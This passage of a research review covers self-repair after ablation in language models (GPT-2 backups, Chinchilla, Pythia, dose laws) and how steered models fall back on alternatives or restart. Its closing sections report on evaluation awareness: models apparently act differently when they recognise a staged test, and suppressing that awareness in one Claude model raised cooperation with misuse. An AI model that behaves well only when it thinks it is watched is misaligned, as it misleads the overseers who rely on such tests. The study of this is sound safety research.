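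The list may also have left out some real backups. Gong and colleagues consider heads 11.1 and 11.6 candidates. Both heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and tend to copy names, but they contribute little in the intact model.

The list of eight backup heads is a poor guide to what the model can still do. Ablating all three name movers and all eight backups left about half of the original margin, and GPT-2 small still got 71% of the sentences right.

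### Searching for backups by ablating twice

Researchers found the eight backups because they knew the circuit well and looked at the direct effects on two particular names. Gong and colleagues propose a more general method, conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a primary set, here the three name movers, and the method ranks every other head by how much more it matters once that set is gone:

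score = E(effect of ablating the head with the primary set gone) − E(effect of ablating it in the intact model)

The effect is the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and E reduces it to one number:

E = p₁(v₁ − v̄)² + p₂(v₂ − v̄)² + …

Here v₁ is the change in the first token's score, p₁ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore the variance of the change. It is zero if every score changes by the same amount, and it gives most weight to tokens the model considers likely. The researchers average E over the test sentences. The method doesn't require the right answer. Scoring all 141 remaining heads took less than six seconds on one graphics processor.

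The subtraction is meant to filter out heads that were already important. A head scores zero if ablating it does the same damage with or without the name movers, however large that damage is.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are impossible to find by examining components one at a time in the intact model. A small example is enough. Suppose the score for "Mary" is

q + (1 − q) × b

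where q is 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they aren't, and b is the output of a backup, normally 1. A third component, n, also has an output of 1 but doesn't affect the score. In the intact model q is 1, so the score is 1 whatever b is. Ablating b changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. Small adjustments to either have no effect, and both have the same output. Any measure based on these facts has to treat the two alike. With the name movers gone, q is 0 and the score equals b, so ablating b takes it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

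The proof covers only a component's own output, the effect of small changes to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. It also assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant, which the backups in GPT-2 small are not. It doesn't rule out measures that relate components to each other. Without removing anything, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers, and this found the known backups almost as well as their own method.

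### Does it find the right heads?

The main test was whether the eight known backups would rank near the top. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best standard method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head with the name movers gone | 0.758 |
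| Output rising and falling with the name movers' | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Attention to "Mary" from the end of the sentence | 0.96 |

Comparing the model before and after the ablation is more informative than examining either state alone. The best standard method estimates each head's importance from gradients, which predict how the margin would respond to small changes. Taking the difference between its estimates before and after the ablation raised its score from 0.665 to 0.938. The method in the last row requires knowing what a name mover does, so it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar circuit.

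Despite the score of 0.941, the top of the list contains many errors. Only four of the eight known backups are in the top eight, and six are in the top twenty. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list.

This comparison risks circularity, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by looking at the model after the ablation, and conditional co-ablation does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names but have little direct effect. Three of the five heads on this list were among the original eight, and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the second list, while ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.444. All the known backups are in the last three layers, so a method could also score well just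 by favouring late heads. But conditional co-ablation still scored 0.909 when it ranked only the heads in those layers.

The ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them lowered the margin and shifted the output. With these as the primary set, the known backups scored about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Rescaling doesn't explain the backups' high score when the name movers are removed. That score rose to 0.983 when the researchers held the normalisation fixed at its intact values.

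### Stopping the backups from responding

To test whether the chosen heads preserve the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then froze other heads, fixing their output at the end of the sentence to its value in the intact model. A frozen head keeps contributing what it did before but can't compensate for the ablation. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied a lot.

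So the backups account for part of the repair. Freezing them should have cancelled the whole 1.113 they had gained, but the margin fell by only about half that. Something else presumably compensated for the frozen backups.

A method can produce a larger drop in this test without finding the backups more accurately. The best standard method on the intact model picked eight heads that included none of the known backups, yet freezing them caused a drop of 1.36. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect gave a set that caused a drop of 1.62, but that set often included head 10.7. Freezing 10.7 makes it keep suppressing "Mary" as if the name movers were still there, which hurts performance but doesn't make 10.7 a backup.

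A stricter test was to ablate the name movers together with the method's top eight heads and see whether the model behaved as it does without the known backups. On individual sentences, the two margins differed by an average of 0.99, which is large relative to the intact margin of 2.57, though Gong and colleagues describe the match as close. Ablating random heads instead of the top eight gave an average difference of 1.24.

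### Eight other models

No other model has a list of known backups, so the wider evidence is less direct. Gong and colleagues tested eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on a different task. The input was a sequence of random tokens repeated once, so the models could predict each token in the second copy from the first. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads in each model. The researchers used each method to choose ten more heads, ablated them together with the primary set, and compared the total damage with that from ablating the primary set and ten random heads.

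Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in all eight models, by factors of 1.88 to 22.46. The average factor was 6.70, with each model family weighted equally. The standard method, which conditional co-ablation had clearly beaten on GPT-2 small, averaged 6.86, even though it uses no information from the ablated model. Choosing each model's next-strongest induction heads worked better than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models.

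This is weak evidence that the method finds backups in other models. It measures how much ablating the chosen heads hurts performance, and Gong and colleagues note that a large drop doesn't identify a backup, since ablating unrelated parts of the model can also ruin performance. Their more direct test checks whether a head's score predicts how much the margin falls when that head is frozen. They ran it on GPT-2 small with four primary sets and three kinds of prompt for each. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123.

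The method also depends heavily on the primary set, which the analyst has to supply. Leaving heads out does little harm, since a single name mover still scored 0.94. Including the wrong heads is worse, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74. For the name task, years of work on one small model had already identified the right heads. No one has a comparable list for most capabilities that someone might want to remove from a large model, so ablating again after a removal has to serve as a broader check for anything that still supports the behaviour.

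## Self-repair in larger language models

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and sentences about who gave whom a drink are a narrow kind of text. Researchers have since found plenty of self-repair in models dozens of times larger and on much more varied text, but they disagree about what it is.

### Ablating whole layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. For each prompt they ablated one layer at a time, either an MLP layer or all the heads of an attention layer together, by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

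They measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the score of the model's top answer and by how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer removes what it adds and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. (They admit that the name isn't quite right, since the model still ends up weaker on average.)

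Late MLP layers also played a part. Many of them lower the score of the top answer in the intact model. Without the attention layer that had been promoting the answer, they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues added up both kinds of response:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before)

In the middle layers, compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. The ablated layer's direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation. Attention layers did more of the compensating after ablations early in the network, whereas at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped suppressing the answer.

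This model was trained without dropout, like the Pythia models that show copy suppression, so it is unclear why it would be robust to damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would make some redundancy useful, but they have no direct evidence for this.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are still a special kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, while it processed a million tokens from its own training data. At each position they recorded the score of the correct next token and calculated

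self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in that score and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score. Replacing its output with that from an unrelated text usually brings its direct effect close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If nothing else in the model responds, the score falls by the full 0.5 and self-repair is zero.

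A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's effect was greatest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, though it was partial on average and very noisy. For the same head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that bore no clear relation to the effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

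Because the formula uses direct effects, these results don't show whether the model would compensate for the loss of a head that affects the output mainly through later heads.

### Repair without a replacement

Some self-repair involves no component taking over. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of each layer run in parallel, so nothing comes after a last-layer head except the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for such heads, and derived its size:

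Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The model divides the residual stream by S before the ablation and by S′ afterwards. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which means the 2% change in scale has cancelled nearly two fifths of the head's effect.

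S usually falls after an ablation because a head that strongly supports the right token tends to point in the same direction as much of the residual stream. Removing the head makes the residual stream smaller, and the model then magnifies what remains. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S fell (S/S′ above 1) on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right token's score, even though that head had been supporting the token.

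Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They limited the share for each token to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from distorting the average. The 30% average could therefore come from a mix of tokens where normalisation cancels the whole effect and tokens where it does nothing.

Another mechanism, called anti-erasure, works like copy suppression in GPT-2 small. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair.

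A few neurons can do much of the self-repair. On over 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect. But the most helpful neurons vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher who wanted to stop the repair would have no short list of neurons to ablate. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

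Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the prediction and that many components each reduce its remaining error. Several heads might be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and leaving a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablated that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job.

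Some evidence supports this hypothesis. In GPT-2 medium, the more of head 21.1's output Rushing and Nanda added to the head's own input, the less the head contributed. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers began copying names when they received the input that normally goes to the name movers. However, heads that do very basic jobs, such as recording the previous word, don't seem to be repaired at all, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. The hypothesis may hold for jobs that several heads can do but not for the more specialised steps in a circuit.

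### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, and that ablation experiments have hidden it. An ordinary ablation compares a model that has a signal with one that doesn't. These two measurements can't distinguish a component that switches on when the signal disappears from one that was responding to the signal all along.

They therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two neurons, which they call the core. Replacing the core's activations with those from the other statement in the pair cut the margin for the right verdict by 53% to 57%.

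Any value v to which a researcher sets a core neuron corresponds to a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the average of the neuron's normal activations on the two statements, and Δ is its normal activation on the other statement minus that on the current one. At λ = +1 the neuron is unchanged. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it takes its normal activation on the other statement.

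As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2. For the true statement, Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which is well past the value for the false statement. For the false statement, Δ is +2, and zeroing the neuron gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but it can be far off for individual pairs. Uncontrolled doses might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

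Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later components contributed at each dose. A component's contribution, E, is how far the margin for the right verdict falls when it gets the activation it would have on the other statement, with the core held at the matching dose. A positive E means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

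where "own" is the contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and contributes less as that signal weakens.

One counterweight in Mistral is neuron 8773 in layer 31, which raises the score of "false" and similar tokens. Its fitted values are −0.393 for *own* and −0.398 for γ.

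| Dose | Core signal | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.393 − 0.398 | −0.791 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.393 | −0.393 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.393 + 0.398 | +0.005 |

The line is close to the measured contributions, which were about −0.76 at +1 and +0.04 at −1. Removing the core's signal roughly halves the neuron's contribution against the right verdict. In a before-and-after comparison, this would count as 0.4 of self-repair, even though the neuron still contributes against the right verdict.

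### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the core. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. So most of the 81 respond to the core, but the test doesn't show whether the response is linear.

To test this, they fitted each line using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variance at these new doses. That is a good fit, but interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave better predictions, and so did fitting a curve. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly straight, with some real curvature. However, the measurements are averages over about 500 pairs of statements in each model, so they could look smooth even if a component switched on abruptly at a different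 dose for each pair.

The law is meant to cover only doses between −1 and +1, the range of activations that the statements produce. Outside this range, the responses level off. The Mistral neuron's contribution reaches about 1.6 at a dose of −5 and is no higher at −7, where the line predicts 2.4.

γ tended to be larger when the core's output direction aligned more closely with a component's input weights, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. The same components also responded in versions of the models from before instruction tuning. Both results suggest that the coupling is part of the trained network rather than an artifact of the experiment. But the alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted γ, so its correlation with γ isn't specific evidence for the law.

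Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small, giving two name movers the outputs they have when the names are exchanged. Of the ten heads in the known circuit that come late enough to respond, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a slope of −0.886. One of the three exceptions, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled 10.7. The result is somewhat fragile, since two of the heads failed the test when the researchers left the intact model out of the fit.

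The main experiment covers a single task with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose the 81 components because their output weights clearly favour or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". We therefore can't use the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays to estimate how common either is in the rest of the network.

### Recruited or released?

If removing a mechanism activates a dormant backup, that backup should contribute nothing in the intact model, and ablating it alone should do no harm. As the original signal weakens, the backup should stay inactive until the signal falls below some threshold. If the removal instead reduces opposition from a component that was already working against the answer, ablating that component alone should improve the answer, and its opposition should start to shrink as soon as the signal weakens.

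Much of the evidence fits release. Chinchilla's late MLP layers, the anti-erasure neurons and head 10.7 all push against the answer in the intact model and push less after an ablation. For about two thirds of the 52 counterweights, *own* is negative, so they still oppose the right verdict when the core's signal is gone. Components like these aren't a fallback, so any correct answers the model still gives must come from somewhere else.

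But a neuron with a negative γ can be a backup rather than an opponent. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an own value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. According to its line, it contributes 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 when the core's signal is gone and 0.188 when the signal is reversed. It does almost nothing until the core weakens, then supports the right verdict, which makes it a backup component in the usual sense. It also follows the dose law, with a coupling to the core that was there all along, so both accounts can be true of one neuron. The dose law is evidence against a sudden switch, but it is compatible with backups.

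The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are harder to explain as released opposition, because they already support the right name slightly and support it more after the ablation. The dose experiment may also have missed what triggers them, because it varies only what differs between the two versions of a sentence. If the backups respond to a signal that some name has been copied, as the iterative inference hypothesis would suggest, that signal could be the same in both versions and stay in place at every dose, whereas zero ablation would remove it. This might explain why the contribution of head 10.6 tripled when Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers but showed no reliable slope in the dose experiment, though nobody has tested this directly.

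Attention layer 20 in Chinchilla may have been recruited, since its contribution to the answer grew after the ablation. But McGrath and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the ablation, so we can't tell whether the contribution would have grown gradually with it.

Release probably accounts for most of the repair by late MLP layers, though some components do take over some of the removed part's function. Gradual responses seem to be more common than sudden ones. For anyone trying to remove a capability, whether a component supports the answer after the removal matters more than whether it was already coupled to the removed part.

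The two sides also measure normalisation's contribution differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, and it includes the magnification of the entire remaining score. Ahmad and colleagues' figure of at most 4.5% is a share of the change in a single later neuron's contribution, from a check on one neuron in each of three models. They calculate that contribution by comparing two runs at the same dose, and the rescaling is nearly identical in both.

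The interventions also differ in how they affect the residual stream. Deleting a head's output tends to shrink the stream, but replacing a neuron's activation with the opposite value doesn't necessarily do so. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew at the larger doses. Rescaling also can't reverse the sign of a neuron's effect, because it multiplies everything by a positive number. Both estimates could be right, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters in ordinary ablations.

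### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and didn't find one. They studied how models distinguish people from things when completing a sentence. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. They compared the average scores of several hundred nouns for people and several hundred nouns for things.

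The researchers searched GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for a circuit made of connections between components. They ran each model on the "flooded" sentence but gave selected connections their activations from the "inspected" sentence. A faithfulness of 1 means that this shifted the model's preference towards people as far as the "inspected" sentence itself would, and 0 means that it did not shift the preference. To test the 20 highest-ranked connections, they then ran the model on the "inspected" sentence and gave only those connections their "flooded" activations.

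| Model | Circuit alone | Model without its top 20 connections | Model without 20 others (most damaging set) | Best circuit found without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The last column shows the results of the search for a backup. Punzo and colleagues removed the top 20 connections, repeated the whole search on the rest, and found nothing that came close to restoring the preference. When they removed the entire original circuit, the best faithfulness was below 0.001 in every model. GPT-2 small has well-documented backups for the name task, but this search found none for the animacy task.

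This is weaker evidence against backups than it appears from the numbers. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and information about the verb seems to enter the circuit there. A backup would need the same information, so cutting that connection could disable the backup along with the original circuit. The removed connections also still carried activations from the "flooded" sentence, which is a dose of −1 in Ahmad and colleagues' terms, so a backup would have had to overcome a false signal as well as replace a missing one.

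The result fits a pattern in Chinchilla, where ablating early layers did a lot of damage even though those layers had almost no direct effect on the answer. Later components can make up for a lost contribution to the output only if the information they need still reaches them.

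## What steered models do instead

When a researcher steers a model away from one concept, the model still has everything else it computed, which may include a second-best way to continue.

### Suppressing a planned rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. After the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, which play much the same role as SAE latents. At the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound were already activating features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected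 the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. The model wrote a new line ending in "habit", which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes as another sensible completion. The earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to "habit". In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

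This fallback works much better than the last-noun cue in the LSTM. The new line rhymes and makes sense, and a reader who hadn't seen the first version wouldn't notice anything missing. The model also needed no new mechanism, because "habit" was already active as its second choice. The features for the rhyming sound were still there, which is presumably why the substitute rhymed.

It is harder to say how often this works. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 500 lines per intervention to estimate how likely each ending was for this couplet. For a wider set of poems, their figure comes from adding a word rather than removing one. They injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It may be better or worse at replacing a word that has been removed. The injected lines often made sense but no longer rhymed.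 One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They describe their examples as successes, and say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts. Setting a feature to a negative value also does more than ablating it, so a false signal may have helped push the model towards "habit".

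Later work suggests that models differ in how they carry a rhyme forward. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they swapped those activations for others, only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering can change the rhyme across many models. Both results can be true, since a model may respond to a strong signal at a position it doesn't normally use. But if a model gets the rhyme from elsewhere, suppressing the plan at the line break would remove something it wasn't using, so an unchanged rhyme wouldn't be evidence of a fallback.

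Lindsey and colleagues found similar substitutions with facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Inhibiting the features for Dallas made it give other state capitals, and inhibiting the features for naming a capital made it give completions that weren't capitals. The wrong answers were plausible because they fitted whatever part of the request was still represented. A test that only checks whether "Austin" has disappeared wouldn't show that the model can still name capitals.

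Suppressing a refusal can also make a model give a fluent but false answer. Anthropic found that Claude says by default that it has too little information to answer a question, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. When Anthropic inhibited the "can't answer" features for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, Claude answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess, though it had no such knowledge of him. Someone who suppresses refusals to find out what a model knows therefore can't treat a confident answer as recovered knowledge, even if the model repeats it.

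### Restarting in mid-answer

In the rhyme experiment, the model adapted to the steering without visibly interrupting itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a more noticeable response, called endogenous steering resistance, in which a model goes off topic, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and starts again. The experiments mostly steered models toward an irrelevant concept and didn't directly remove anything. They still matter for removals because developers use the same kind of intervention to take concepts out, and a model may change course after the part of its answer that a test checks.

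The researchers gave five models from the Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families 38 requests to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability. In each trial, they picked a random SAE latent unrelated to the request and steered the model towards it at every token.

If the steering is too weak, the model answers normally, and if it is too strong, the output becomes repetitive or meaningless. The model reacts more strongly to some latents than to others, so McKenzie and colleagues searched for a separate strength for each latent, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 out of 100. Another model scored the answers, and unsteered ones averaged about 90. Most steered answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed, with few in between. Some answers in every batch needed no correction.

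In one trial, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75, with the second attempt losing points for bringing in Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restart improved the answer |
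|---|---|---|
| No steering, all models | 0% | 0% |
| Steering, Llama-3.3-70B | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The same, with 26 latents zeroed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Restarts occurred in 3.8% of 4,877 steered trials and in none of 7,892 unsteered ones, so the steering clearly causes them. The four smaller models all stayed below 1%, and McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to size, architecture or training. Steering with directions taken from Wikipedia topics gave 3.6%, which suggests the effect doesn't depend on using SAE latents. Calibration mattered. When the researchers used the same strength for every latent, restarts peaked at 2.7%, at a strength slightly below the calibrated average.

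These figures count only explicit restarts. The researchers also tried to measure gradual recovery with a second scoring prompt, but didn't use it because a person gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers it had scored 8 or more. The smaller models may therefore recover silently more often than the figures suggest.

### What triggers a restart, and what follows it

A model might restart because it detects a disturbance in its own activations, or because it reacts to the off-topic text it has just written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers that had later recovered and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. With steering on in a matched comparison, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of those. So the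 text alone can trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

The text doesn't explain as easily why the model stays on topic after a restart while the steering continues. Perhaps a few on-topic sentences keep the next ones on topic. To check, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and compared three kinds of passage, all written under steering. Passages with nothing before them averaged 8.7 for relevance. Those that followed an on-topic text of the same length as the corrected part averaged 30.4, and those the model wrote after restarting averaged 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement.

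The other half is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. McKenzie and colleagues count a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, so the 447 corrected texts were selected for having gone well, while the passages they were compared with were not. This selection may explain part of the gap. The wording may also contribute, since "that was off topic, here is how to calculate a probability" probably establishes the subject more firmly than an ordinary paragraph about probability. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the wording may matter, and also suggest that restarting may activate other internal mechanisms.

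To find the mechanism itself, they shuffled the model's normal answers so that each followed the wrong request, then searched for latents that distinguished the matched pairs from the mismatched ones. They found 26 such latents. Zeroing all of them cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, so about three quarters of the restarts remained. Zeroing random latents that were active equally often and equally strongly did not reduce successful restarts, which rose slightly from 3.8% to 4.2%. The 26 latents therefore contribute to restarting, but the model can restart without them. On 20 new requests, zeroing them had a somewhat larger effect, cutting successful restarts by 30% to 45%.

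Roughly half of the 26 are more active on off-topic text and the rest on on-topic text, and zeroing either half had a similar effect. This doesn't fit the idea that they simply detect off-topic text. It is also unclear whether the surviving restarts come from a backup component, as in self-repair after ablation, or from parts of the same mechanism that the search missed. The off-topic text remains available at every later layer and word, so the model may have many ways to react to it.

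A restart phrase such as "wait" is poor evidence of recovery by itself. After McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. A test of recovery therefore has to score what the model writes after the restart phrase.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Developers look for misconduct by staging situations, such as a user asking a model for help with a crime. Models increasingly recognise these situations as tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it represents the situation as a test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Researchers can investigate this by finding directions in the model's activations associated with being tested, suppressing them, and running the scenarios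 again.

Anthropic used steering to suppress a mechanism in Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) presented in April as Anthropic's most capable model so far. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the suppression increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse. The steering itself could have caused some of this increase, so it may not all reflect how the model really behaves.

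Awareness of being tested has since become more common. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voices this awareness significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of staged audits, and a judge model scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge found that an internal representation of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%.

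cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection seems right. A model could refuse a harmful request because it takes the request for a test, but it could also go along with a harmful plan because it treats the victims as fictional. Suppressing awareness would make conduct look worse in the first case and better in the second, and the 43% could contain both.

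### Little awareness to suppress

Even showing that the suppression works is hard in smaller open models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They found a direction by averaging the difference in activations within 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.

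At the best layer, this direction distinguished real conversations from test questions fairly well in every model. A random direction did not, so the result wasn't just a general property of the activations. But the models rarely mentioned being tested. Another model rated their answers from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for adapting strategically to the test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0.

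Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models. Pushing three of them towards the "AI evaluator" side made them mention tests more, with gains of about 0.7 points for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Pushing towards the "real user" side didn't reliably lower the score, because it was already close to zero. We therefore can't tell from this score whether the steering removed an unspoken awareness of being tested or did nothing.

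The direction also poorly predicts which answers will mention a test. The correlation between the internal reading and the score stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher peak correlation. Steering at large strengths also broke the output. Qwen3-32B, for example, returned empty responses at some combinations of strength and layer, and the researchers excluded those settings from the averages. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring what a model writes about tests, but it could mislead in a study of misconduct, because an empty response contains no misconduct but doesn't show good behaviour either.

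### Ordinary behaviour or damage?

If a model behaves worse after such steering, that may be how it would behave in real use. The steering may also have pushed its activations into states that never normally occur, which could make refusals fail before the text stops being fluent.

The direction may also represent more than awareness of a test. The one from Heidari and colleagues reflects the difference between talking to a person and to a machine. A direction found in staged audits might include a general signal that something is wrong with the request. Subtracting it would then make the model worse at recognising malicious users, including real ones. This would fit the increase in cooperation with misuse in Mythos Preview, and it would mean that the steered model behaves worse than the ordinary one does in deployment.

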